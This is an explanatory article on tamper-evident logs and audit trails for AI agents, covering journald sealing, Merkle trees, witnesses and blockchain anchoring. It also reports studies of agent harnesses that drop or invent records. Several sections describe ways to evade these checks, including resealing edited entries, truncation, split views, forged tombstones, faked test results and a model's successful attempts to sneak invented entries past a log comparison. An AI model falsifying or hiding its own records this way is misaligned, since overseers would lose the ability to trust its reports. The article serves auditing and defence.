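Most Linux distributions install journald, a logging program that is part of systemd. It has offered forward-secure sealing since 2012, though an administrator has to set up the keys first. In *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, Dörre and Ottenhues found three flaws that had been there from the beginning, none of which involved breaking the cryptography.

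Journald changes its key every 15 minutes by default, and at the end of each period it seals that period's entries with a MAC. *Practical Secure Logging* (Marson and Poettering, 2013) describes the key generator, which lets the verifier compute the key for any period directly. The verifier can therefore check one night in a long log without starting from the first entry. However, entries have no protection until their period ends. An intruder who breaks in at 02:25 can rewrite everything since 02:15, including the approval and the restart.

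The worst flaw let an intruder rewrite any past entry. The verification tool rejected entries newer than the key that sealed them, but accepted older ones. An intruder who broke in at 03:20 could remove the seals from 02:15 onwards, edit the approval and reseal everything with the current key. The tool would report no problem, so erasing the 02:15 key gave no protection.

The second flaw let an intruder truncate the log undetected. Journald wrote no seal for a period without entries, so the tool accepted gaps. An intruder could cut off an hour of sealed entries and resume logging with the current key, and the missing hour would look like one in which nothing was logged.

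The third flaw was in the indexes that journald uses to find entries quickly, such as all the entries from one service. The seal doesn't cover these indexes, because they change whenever a new entry arrives, and the tool checked them only partly. An intruder could alter an index so that an investigator who displayed only the checkout's entries would miss some of them, even though the hidden entries were still in the file with their seals intact.

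| Flaw | Repair | Status in systemd 255 (December 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| A new key can seal old entries | Reject any entry whose time is outside its key's period | Merged |
| Missing periods look quiet | Seal every period, even an empty one, and reject gaps | Merged in a weaker form |
| Altered indexes hide entries | Check the indexes fully | Patch offered, but not among those merged |

The second repair is weaker than the one Dörre and Ottenhues proposed because journald still writes an extra seal, without changing the key, when it stops (for a reboot, for example). If journald stopped during the last full period before the break-in, an intruder can delete the entries written after the stop and resume logging unnoticed.

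Dörre and Ottenhues reported the flaws in January 2023, and the developers stopped replying in March. The two researchers published their findings in June and submitted the fixes themselves in August. According to *CVE-2023-31437*, the page on the index flaw in the US vulnerability database NVD, the developers reportedly denied that any of the findings was a security vulnerability. The database lists the index flaw as disputed. It's hard to agree with the developers about the first flaw, because sealing is supposed to defend against an intruder who can rewrite past entries.

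Journald's documentation promised only protection from "unnoticed alteration", so Dörre and Ottenhues defined that protection precisely. Their definition describes an attacker who chooses messages for the log, lets some periods pass, breaks in and receives the current key. The attacker wins by producing a log that passes verification but shows different entries for any period that ended before the break-in. Dörre and Ottenhues proved that an attacker who wins against a simplified model of their full repair could also forge a MAC from one of those periods. The proof doesn't cover the indexes, which the model leaves out.

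Another difficulty with changing keys by the clock is that anyone who can briefly push the clock far ahead can make the machine erase keys it still needs. Systemd's co-creator Lennart Poettering explains in *Tempering the Logging Data when Knowing the Verification Key / Time Synchronization* that journald handles a forward jump of the clock by computing several new keys at once. After a backward jump, it no longer has the key for the earlier time.

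### Seals in current agent logs

Agent developers have mostly gone back to simpler chains. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a common log format for agents, which he revised in August. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it has no official standing. Each entry contains the SHA-256 hash of the complete previous entry:

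$$\text{prev\_hash}(N) = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{entry}(N-1))$$

Signatures are optional. Without them, the scheme is the plain hash chain described above, and anyone who can write to the log can recompute it. They can change the newest entry without recomputing any hashes, because no hash covers it until the next entry arrives.

Every session starts a new chain with an empty hash, so deleting a whole session breaks no link. The only trace might be an entry in another session that delegated the work. The format has a closing entry with a hash over the whole session, but the draft only recommends writing it. If that entry is missing, the draft advises that monitoring systems add one recording a crash, so a session that an attacker cut short would look like one that crashed. Sharif recommends storing the session's hash in a separate append-only system, which would show if someone truncated a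 session after it closed.

The draft also has to allow for privacy laws that let people demand that a company erase their data. The operator replaces the erased entry with a "tombstone" that contains the original entry's hash, and verifiers accept the broken link when they find a tombstone. An attacker could misuse this to erase the engineer's refusal. The forgery requires no key, because the next entry already contains the hash that the tombstone needs, and the draft doesn't call for a new signature. The tombstone keeps the original entry's signature, which can't match the new content. Requiring a new signature from whoever authorised the deletion would prevent this.

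For agents with a certified identity, the draft recommends that a separate program, such as a gateway, write the log and sign it with its own key. Sharif argues that such a program has no incentive to omit or alter entries. That is true of a gateway run by an outside company, but less so of one run by the operator, who may have caused the accident. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), another Internet-Draft, the platform that runs the log signs the entries. The agent never holds the key, but the platform could still rewrite the entries.

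*BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes these limits more openly than most designers do. The software checks genome-editing plans written by AI agents, decides whether to allow, flag or refuse each one, and records its decisions in a hash chain. The paper states that the same administrator controls the log and the verifier, and could truncate the log or rewrite it from any point. The chain therefore detects accidents and tampering by people without administrator rights, but not a rewrite by the administrator.

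BioFirewall can use a keyed chain, and its verifier accepts a count and a latest hash from outside, but whoever installs the software has to provide the outside store for them. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues also acknowledge that, by default, the key that signs the software's "passports" for plans is in the same process as the screening program. Each passport made with that key is marked as such in its signed part, so a verifier can refuse it. For real use, they call for a separate signing service and a verifier that cannot sign.

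### Five hundred tampering trials

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a keyed chain on logs of people's signed decisions about whether a halted agent may resume. The seal on each entry is a MAC over the entry's number, its content and the previous MAC, the same construction as $t_i$ above. Fernandez tried five kinds of tampering, each on 100 logs of ten entries, and the verifier detected the tampering in all 500. The last two rows of the table show attacks that the experiment did not include, with results derived from the formula.

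| Change to the log | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a middle entry | Caught | Its MAC no longer matches its content |
| Delete the middle entry | Caught | The next entry contains a MAC that is no longer before it |
| Swap the first two entries | Caught | The numbers and previous MACs are out of order |
| Replace a MAC with random characters | Caught | A random value has one chance in $2^{256}$ of being right |
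| Forge the first MAC and copy it into the second entry | Caught | The first MAC doesn't match the first entry |
| Delete the last three entries | Would pass without an outside count | The first seven entries are a valid chain |
| Edit the fifth entry and recompute six MACs with $K$ | Would pass | Every MAC is correct |

None of the simulated attackers had $K$, and none cut off the end of the log. Under those conditions, correct code catches every change, except with negligible probability. The 100 percent detection rate is therefore evidence that the program computes and compares the MACs properly. This evidence is useful because journald's worst flaw was a missing comparison that a suitable test would have found. But the rate doesn't measure how well the log would withstand a real intruder. Deleting entries from the end doesn't break the chain, although Fernandez writes that any deletion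 does.

The program that writes the log needs $K$ while it runs, so an intruder who takes over that program could carry out both of the missing attacks. The intruder still couldn't invent or change a decision, because a person signs each one with a private key kept outside the system. But the intruder could delete a refusal, renumber the entries that followed it and reseal them.

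## Getting outsiders to hold the log to one history

An operator who holds every key can rewrite a log and reseal it, so outsiders need their own evidence of what the log used to contain. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) acknowledges this limit for the hash-chained log of a gateway that authorizes agents' tool calls.

Suppose the shop's insurer records the latest hash every night. With a hash chain, the insurer can confirm that entries have only been added to the log since the night before, but it has to fetch every new entry and recompute the chain. To check one old entry, it has to work through every entry after it. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) gives the size of a proof that one random event is present in a log of 80 million events as 800 MB with a hash chain and 3 KB with the paper's own design, a form of Merkle tree.

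### A Merkle tree over eight entries

A Merkle tree hashes the entries, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, the root. Take the shop's six entries and two more, for the end of the retraining run and the release of the new model. If $m_i$ is the text of entry $i$, the lowest two levels are

$$v_i = H(0 \,\|\, m_i), \qquad v_{1:2} = H(1 \,\|\, v_1 \,\|\, v_2)$$

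and the higher levels follow the second formula. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define the tree this way. The 0 and 1 at the front stop anyone from passing off two joined hashes as an entry.

| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Root | $v_{1:8}$ |
| Halves | $v_{1:4}$, $v_{5:8}$ |
| Pairs | $v_{1:2}$, $v_{3:4}$, $v_{5:6}$, $v_{7:8}$ |
| Entries | $v_1$, $v_2$, $v_3$, $v_4$, $v_5$, $v_6$, $v_7$, $v_8$ |

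The operator signs a checkpoint, a short note of the log's length (8) and its root. Suppose the insurer has this checkpoint and a copy of the engineer's approval, entry 3, and wants to know whether the approval is in the log. The operator sends an inclusion proof consisting of $v_4$, $v_{1:2}$ and $v_{5:8}$. The insurer then does the following:

1. It hashes the approval to get $v_3$.
2. It hashes $v_3$ with $v_4$ to get $v_{3:4}$.
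3. It hashes $v_{1:2}$ with $v_{3:4}$ to get $v_{1:4}$.
4. It hashes $v_{1:4}$ with $v_{5:8}$ and compares the result with the root in the checkpoint.

If the two match, the approval is the third entry, and the insurer did not need to see the other seven. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a million entries, the proof needs $\lceil \log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \rceil = 20$ hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

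A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains an older one unchanged. At 03:00 the log had six entries, and the insurer kept that checkpoint, whose root was $H(1 \,\|\, v_{1:4} \,\|\, v_{5:6})$. The operator now sends $v_{1:4}$, $v_{5:6}$ and $v_{7:8}$, and the insurer checks them:

1. It hashes $v_{1:4}$ with $v_{5:6}$, which must give the old root.
2. It hashes $v_{5:6}$ with $v_{7:8}$ to get $v_{5:8}$.
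3. It hashes $v_{1:4}$ with $v_{5:8}$, which must give the new root.

If the operator had edited entry 3 after 03:00, the new tree would have a different $v_{1:4}$, and no single value could produce both roots. Laurie and colleagues bound this proof at $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ hashes, or at most 21 for a million entries. The check also exposes truncation, because a log that has lost entries can't extend the old checkpoint.

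Crosby and Wallach assume that the operator may be dishonest from the start, whereas forward-secure seals depend on the machine being honest until a break-in. In Crosby and Wallach's design, whoever adds an entry immediately asks for an inclusion proof, because an operator who knows that nobody will check a new entry can tamper with it undetected. Auditors ask for consistency proofs between the checkpoints they receive. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, far more than most agents produce.

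Crosby and Wallach also found a safer way to delete old entries than leaving tombstones. Each value in the tree includes a summary of the entries beneath it, such as their latest expiry date, and the hash covers that summary. The operator can then remove a branch and prove that it held only expired entries.

### Two logs with valid proofs

An operator can pass all these checks and still deceive people by keeping two logs. Suppose the engineer wrote "do not restart, sale in progress" before the harness restarted the checkout. The operator shows her a log that contains her warning, and shows the insurer a log without it. Each log has its own tree that only grows, so the engineer gets a valid inclusion proof for her warning, the insurer gets a valid consistency proof every night, and neither notices anything wrong.

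This deception, called a split view, works because every proof relates to one root, and the two readers have different roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a split view defeats their auditing and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

The engineer and the insurer can expose the split view by comparing checkpoints. If they find two different roots for the same length, both signed by the operator, they have proof of cheating that they can show to anyone. If the lengths differ, they can ask the operator for a consistency proof, which it can't supply. The operator also can't merge the two logs, so it has to keep the two readers from ever comparing checkpoints.

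Crosby and Wallach have everyone who adds an event immediately pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors, who exchange checkpoints with each other. Each checkpoint needs only one honest auditor to check it. But a log's readers often don't know who the other readers are. An engineer may never have heard of the insurer who reads the same log, and an operator who controls the network between them can block the exchange.

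### Witnesses

A witness compares checkpoints on behalf of all the readers. It is an outside party that signs a checkpoint after checking that it extends the last one. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, adds witnesses to a small service where people look up each other's encryption keys. Publishing a checkpoint takes four steps:

1. The log sends each witness the new checkpoint, with a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that the witness signed.
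2. The witness checks the proof against its stored copy of that last checkpoint.
3. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new checkpoint in place of the old one and returns its own signature, a cosignature.
4. The log attaches the cosignatures, and readers reject any checkpoint that has too few.

Witnesses need little storage because they keep only one checkpoint per log, however long the log grows. Valsorda's service requests cosignatures from three witnesses at once and waits for two of them, which adds less than a second. In an example from the specification *tlog cosignature*, the cosigned checkpoint for a log of 20,852,163 entries is only five lines long: the log's name, its length, its root, the log's signature and a witness's cosignature.

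Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a single witness can establish that a log is append-only, but several must agree to rule out a split view. Witnesses don't check the contents of the entries.

The number of dishonest witnesses needed for a split view depends on how many cosignatures the reader and the auditor each require. Suppose there are $n$ witnesses, a reader requires cosignatures from $r$ of them, and an auditor, who inspects the entries, requires $a$. If the two accept conflicting histories, at least $r + a - n$ witnesses must have signed both. An honest witness never does this, so at least that many must be dishonest.

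| Witnesses | Reader requires | Auditor requires | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |

Valsorda writes that readers are safe unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log, but this is true only if auditors check the cosignatures of every witness. In his setup, readers and auditors both require two of three, and his company, Geomys, runs one of the three witnesses as well as the keyserver. A dishonest Geomys could therefore maintain a split view by itself, showing readers one history and auditors another. Its own witness would sign both histories, and the other two witnesses would each see a different one. The keyserver is a demonstration, but a company that copies this setup shouldn't count its own witness. If auditors instead require every witness, a single offline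 witness stops them.

Independent witnesses are still scarce. Transparency.dev reports that custodians have installed 15 dedicated witness devices, but one team at Google is responsible for all of them. In spring 2026, Google offered witnesses for testing and staging and was still preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes a staging witness that the company tested with 50,000 logs and a production witness still under construction.

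An operator can also hide recent entries by replaying an old checkpoint. The checkpoint's cosignatures are genuine, so an auditor who checks only those will miss everything added since. The auditing tool in Valsorda's first version had this flaw. The fix was about 15 lines of code that check the time in the witnesses' cosignatures.

### Certificate Transparency and its successors

Much of this technology comes from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A site's owner can search the logs for certificates issued to an impostor.

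Browsers accept a certificate once a log has signed a promise to add it, even if the log hasn't added it yet. Chrome's policy gave logs up to 24 hours to keep that promise, and when the Chrome team proposed shortening the limit, every operator's logs used the full 24 hours. An agent's log needs something faster, because a harmful restart takes seconds. Someone who has the signed promise can prove that the log didn't keep it, but only after the damage is done.

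The web is now replacing this design. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt would close its original logs on 28 February 2026 and write only to logs of a newer type, Static CT. As the next step, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) proposes building logging into the certificate itself, so that a certificate can arrive with its own inclusion proof. Cloudflare, the first large issuer, is scheduled to start in early 2027 (Zorz, 2026, *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027*). Google plans to have such certificates in production by the end of 2027, according to *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026).

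### Receipts for signed statements

SCITT, a more general architecture, became a proposed standard in June 2026, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues designed it for statements about software, such as test results and lists of components. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. Anyone with the service's public key can check the receipt offline.

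The same steps would work for the engineer's approval. Her phone signs it and registers it with a service outside the shop, and the checkout server won't restart without a receipt from that service. The operator can still delete the approval from the shop's own log, but not from the service's.

SCITT requires a service to show everyone the same sequence of statements, but leaves the method to each service. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, while consistency proofs are optional. A receipt by itself therefore doesn't rule out a split view, so the service still needs witnesses or a similar check. The issuer can also register a statement with several services, which makes it harder for any one of them to hide it.

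Birkholz and colleagues state that registration doesn't make a statement true. Issuers can register false statements or hold some back, and the order of registration need not match the order of signing. They also allow a service whose key was stolen to roll its log back to a point before the theft and continue under new keys. To a witness, this looks the same as truncation, so the service would have to announce the rollback and start a new series of checkpoints.

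### Places to anchor a checkpoint

Anchoring means storing a checkpoint with an outside party who cannot be made to change it. An attacker can still rewrite entries made since the last anchor, so the interval between anchors determines how much recent history they can change.

| Place | Whom readers must trust | Cost | Recent history exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Whoever controls the device, and its maker | The device, with no fee per checkpoint | Everything since the last write |
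| Timestamping authority | The authority, and the safety of its key | Low | Everything since the last token |
| Transparency log | The log's operator, or enough of its witnesses | Low for users | Everything since the last checkpoint, plus the log's delay, from under a second to 24 hours |
| Public blockchain | The network's continued operation, and the permanence of its records | About $0.002 to $7 per checkpoint | Everything since the last anchor, plus the time until it is final |

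Write-once storage can leave log entries open to alteration for the shortest time, because a machine can write each entry there immediately. But Crosby and Wallach point out that such devices are secure only if they work correctly. Someone other than the operator also needs to hold the device, or the operator can replace it with one that contains a different history.

A timestamping authority signs any hash it receives without checking whether that hash extends an earlier one. The operator could get valid tokens for both versions of a split log, so the tokens prevent backdating but not a split view.

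Running a transparency log costs more than using one. Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs* puts the cost of running Tuscolo, the first Static CT log, at about $10,000 a year. The shop could instead run its own small log and ask outside witnesses to cosign its checkpoints, which public witnesses do for free.

### Agent Flight Recorder

The blockchain prices come from Bindschaedler and colleagues, whose Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain, Merkle trees and anchoring. For each agent action, the recorder stores what the model proposed, which safety rules applied, who approved, what ran, what changed, what information the agent used, which software versions were running, and who delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers to log it.

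The full details go into encrypted storage, and the log itself contains their hash. Each event has its own key, so an auditor who investigates three events out of a thousand can read those three and no others. Every 100 events form an epoch with its own Merkle tree. If $M_t$ is the root of that tree, the recorder computes

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

and publishes $R_t$ on a blockchain with a pointer to the previous value. Deleting a whole epoch breaks the sequence. A reader with an event's record and Merkle proof can compute $R_t$ and compare it with the published value, without seeing the event's details.

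Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five configurations, each adding one layer. They simulated a log of 10,000 events and attacked it at ten positions, including the last two. The fork attack records a second history that branches from the first.

| Configuration | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits caught | Deletions caught | Reorderings caught | Forks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
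| Plain log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With structured events | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With blockchain anchors | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Compared with a plain log, the full system adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event. The paper describes the added amounts as 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those are totals. On 38 events from real coding agents, the full system added about 14 microseconds per event. Both per-event delays are negligible compared with a tool call that reads a file or uses a network. Signing an anchor takes tens of milliseconds, but happens only once per epoch.

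As expected, the hash chain missed changes to the last event, but the Merkle tree caught them because the recorder had already stored the event's hash when it closed the epoch. Until the recorder anchored the root, an intruder who could also replace the stored hashes would escape that check. The test's 10,000 events fill exactly 100 epochs, so no attack hit an unfinished epoch, the weakest part of the log, where an intruder can still rewrite events freely.

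To test forks, Bindschaedler and colleagues compared the second history's roots with the anchored ones, and every root differed. A copy of the roots on a write-once disc or held by a witness would have given the same result. The experiment therefore supports keeping the roots outside the operator's control. It gives no reason to prefer a blockchain, and it tested no other kind of anchor.

The structured events helped investigators more than the cryptography did. In a simulated attack, a text search of the plain log for safety-rule decisions returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned just that one. An ordinary log with the same fields would have this advantage too.

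The cost of anchoring depends on the size of the epoch. A rollup is a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. For 100,000 events at one event a second, the projected costs are:

| Events per epoch | History exposed | Cost on a rollup | Cost on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

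Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated costs by measuring the computing work of 100 transactions on a test network and multiplying it by assumed prices. The estimate leaves out the charge that rollups usually make for publishing data on Ethereum, so real costs would be somewhat higher and change with the market.

A system that logs few events should anchor its log at fixed time intervals rather than after a set number of events. At six entries a night, the shop would need more than two weeks to fill an epoch of 100, and an intruder could rewrite any of those entries before they were anchored. Anchoring every ten minutes would cost about $120 a year at the projected rollup price.

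### Whether a blockchain is worth using

Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for a public blockchain when the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on anyone to trust. This would be the case for a stranger harmed by the shop's agent. But they concede that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and that a transparency log or timestamping authority may be better for two parties with an agreed auditor.

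That concession covers many of the likely cases. Companies whose agents deal with each other usually sign a contract first, and the contract can name the witnesses. A blockchain also requires prior arrangements. Readers must know which account belongs to the recorder, because the operator could anchor a second history under another account. They also need the entries and proofs, which the operator stores. If the operator withholds them, the published root proves only that some log existed. The operator can also delay an anchor while it edits recent entries, so somebody has to check that anchors arrive on time.

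Their comparison assumes that readers of a transparency log must trust its operator. That is fair for a log without witnesses. If several organisations witness the log, readers depend on enough of them being honest, and no single one can rewrite the history. The blockchain's remaining advantage is that its independent participants already exist, while production witnesses are only starting to appear.

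For its most dangerous actions, the shop can eliminate the exposed interval. The checkout server can wait to restart the service until outside witnesses have cosigned a checkpoint that includes the engineer's approval. With witnesses as fast as Valsorda's, this would delay the restart by less than a second.

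## Finding events that were left out or invented

Seals and witnesses protect whatever is in the log, even if it is false or incomplete. So when Dai and colleagues made a coding harness write 28 false records, the hash chain verified on all of them.

That test was one part of *Hearsay*, which asks who could check an agent's record at all.

### How far readers can trust a harness's own record

None of the sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, and one of those added a checksum over its own log. The other thirteen had nothing of the kind. For the audit, a language model read the source code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from a second company repeated the work, agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also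 found no record that an outsider could check independently.

Records can lose events even when nobody intends it. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sends several at once, or a call with an argument the harness doesn't accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record was missing tool calls, though it looked complete and orderly. Across all 28 runs, 37 of the model's 412 calls were missing. Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, 33 would mislead a reader, and all but two of those came from SWE-agent.

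Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader could notice that a record had been altered. They copied 115 records of coding runs and, in each copy, removed one entry, changed one (turning a failed test into a passed one, for example) or added one for an event that never happened. They refined the changes until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick the altered one. Three models and a panel of twenty people then read one version at a time.

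| Reader | Named the fault the agent was fixing | Called altered records altered | Called clean records altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's 85 percent is less impressive than it looks, because it also suspected two clean records in five. A warning from Claude is worth following up, since it rarely suspected a clean record, but its silence means little. (A smaller group of people did the fault-naming test, on one record per task.)

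Omissions were especially hard for the models to notice. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records from which the harness had omitted a reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of the 14 incomplete records and 11 of 14 honest ones, so it accepted incomplete records more often than honest ones. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their quotations that rested on more than the agent's own words.

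### A second record of the same run

A harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings. Dai and colleagues add a second writer, outside the harness, that keeps its own record of both. One part is a proxy that logs every request to the model and every reply. The other logs which processes start, which files change and, in later tests, whether each process reported success when it ended. The resulting ledger is append-only, with a hash chain and timestamps from an outside source.

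A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record, piece by piece. Anything that appears only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and anything that appears only in the record was invented or changed. The program skips some text that a harness legitimately writes without sending it to the model.

On the 28 records with deliberate falsehoods, the comparison found all 28. The harder tests used records on which nobody had developed the rules.

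| Test | Alterations found | Clean records flagged as containing inventions or changes |
|---|---|---|
| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with only the exceptions chosen beforehand |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm figure in the first row is unreliable because Dai and colleagues wrote some of the exceptions after reading those records. The figure in the second row doesn't have this problem. The comparison reported omissions in 15 of its 84 clean records, but these were the tool calls that SWE-agent had really lost. The rules were also strict enough to detect mismatches. When the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different run, the program flagged every one.

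One of the two alterations it missed in the second test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in the last tool output of a run. The harness never sends a run's last output back to the model, so the proxy had no copy. The process log can show that a test failed, but not what the test printed.

Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and the ledger, and had it make 100 attempts to get an invented entry past the comparison. All 65 attempts with new text failed, and all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence succeeded, because the program checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. A stricter version lets each ledger entry match only one entry in the record. After a one-line fix, it caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

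In the most difficult case, the harness replaced a failed test's output with a passing one before either the model or the record received it, so the proxy logged the false output as genuine traffic. The process log revealed all 11 of these substitutions and raised no false alarms in 14 untampered runs. All of this evidence comes from coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, in a sandbox that one team controlled.

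### When the records can settle a claim

A second record also affects what an auditor may conclude. Suppose a customer who lost a basket doubts the shop's statement that an engineer approves every restart. Zhao argues that nobody can check such a statement until it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The shop might restate its claim to say that in March, every restart command from the agent had an earlier approval naming the service to be restarted. The records would be the harness's log, the log of a gateway that every command must pass through, and the log of an outside service that registers the engineer's approvals.

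| Verdict | When the auditor reaches it |
|---|---|
| Contradicted | The records establish that at least one of these restarts had no approval |
| Supported | The evidence covers every restart, and each had an approval |
| Undecidable | Neither of the above; the auditor names the missing record |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar test to single actions, where a missing field can leave the result undecidable. A claim about a whole month also needs evidence that no action is missing.

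One authenticated exception refutes the claim that every restart was approved, even if many other entries are lost. To establish an exception, the auditor has to show that the agent sent the restart command and that no approval existed. Showing that no approval existed requires a complete approval log, because an approval missing from a damaged log may still have been given. In one of Zhao's examples, a firm loses an hour of its permission log while moving its storage. Zhao concludes that an auditor can't decide whether the email sent in that hour was permitted, and reports the lost log as a separate failure. An operator who expects a bad verdict could exploit this by deliberately losing the log, so a contract might treat a missing approval record as a violation.

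Supporting the claim takes more. Imagine two versions of March. In the first, $w_1$, the agent restarts two services, both with approval. In the second, $w_2$, it also restarts a third without approval and leaves that restart out of its log. If $R(w)$ stands for the records an auditor reads and $f$ for the rule that turns them into a verdict, then

$$R(w_1) = R(w_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(R(w_1)) = f(R(w_2))$$

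An auditor with only the agent's log must give both months the same verdict. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong for the second month and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first. The gateway's log contains the third restart, so an auditor who also has that log can tell the two months apart.

Zhao's proofs assume that the gateway's log is accurate and that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. *Hearsay* shows that a harness can both omit and invent actions. An auditor should therefore start from the gateway's entries and use the agent's log to explain them, not to establish that something happened. Zhao has not tried the method on a real audit, and the conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

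### The case for relying on a signed log

Many products assume the opposite. The documentation for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit says developers need a tamper-proof log to answer an auditor who asks, "What exactly did this agent do, and who authorised it?" Sharif presents hash chains with optional signatures as a way to address the EU's logging requirements.

A signature stops the harness's operator from disowning an entry later, so a false entry becomes evidence against whoever signed it once the truth is known. Edits made after an accident are also a danger, and a seal with an outside checkpoint exposes them with little effort. If the writer has no stake in the dispute, these protections may be all an auditor needs.

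But the truth has to come out from somewhere else, because an omitted restart leaves nothing to sign.

A better approach is to allow an action only after the decision to allow it has been recorded. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a program that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. The program stores each decision in a hash chain before answering, and doesn't permit the call if it can't store the decision. Of the 70 test runs, 65 included one of 13 faults, such as a crashed database or a full disk. Clients received 125,112 decisions across the runs, and the chain contained all of them.

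Shaw then set the database to confirm each write before it reached the disk. Over five runs, crashing the database erased 7 decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. All five shortened chains still passed verification. Shaw found the losses by comparing the chains with the clients' own records.

The main experiment also produced the opposite mismatch. The chain held 287 decisions for which the client never got an answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the client's usual two-second deadline. A recorded permission therefore doesn't prove that the action ran. Shaw ran the tests on one laptop and assumed an honest operator and an agent that sends every call through the program.

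According to Shaw, the latest revision of Sharif's draft requires an entry before any high-risk action and adds signed statements of completeness. The first requirement is useful if the server that carries out the action enforces it, because the harness then can't get its restart without making the entry. The shop then relies on the server as well as the signed log. A signed statement of completeness is still only the writer's claim, but it gives an auditor something specific to disprove.

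### Comparing the shop's log with a gateway's

Suppose the hosting company runs the gateway and stores an entry for each command before passing it on. The harness gives every command an operation number, which both logs contain. After one night, the two logs look like this:

| Operation | Harness's log | Gateway's log | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:15:02, read the checkout's memory use | 02:15:01, the same | Match |
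| 2 | 02:16:12, restart the checkout | 02:16:12, the same | Match |
| 3 | 02:17:30, make a test purchase | No entry | Only in the harness's log |
| 4 | No entry | 02:31:05, restart the payment service | Only in the gateway's log |
| 5 | 02:40:10, add 1 server | 02:40:11, add 4 servers | Different arguments |
| 6 | 02:52:20 and 02:52:40, clear the cache | 02:52:20, clear the cache | One entry too many |

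Let $A$ be the harness's entries and $G$ the gateway's, each reduced to the operation number, the command and its arguments. The auditor pairs off identical entries, using each only once, and looks at what remains:

$$G - A = \{\text{restart payments},\ \text{add 4 servers}\}$$

$$A - G = \{\text{test purchase},\ \text{add 1 server},\ \text{second cache clearing}\}$$

The harness has six entries and the gateway five, so an auditor who compared only the totals would infer a single discrepancy. Looking up each harness entry at the gateway would miss the payment restart, while looking up each gateway entry in the harness would miss the test purchase and the extra cache clearing. An auditor who checked only whether the gateway had an entry for clearing the cache would accept both of the harness's copies. The attacking model found this weakness in the first version of Dai and colleagues' program.

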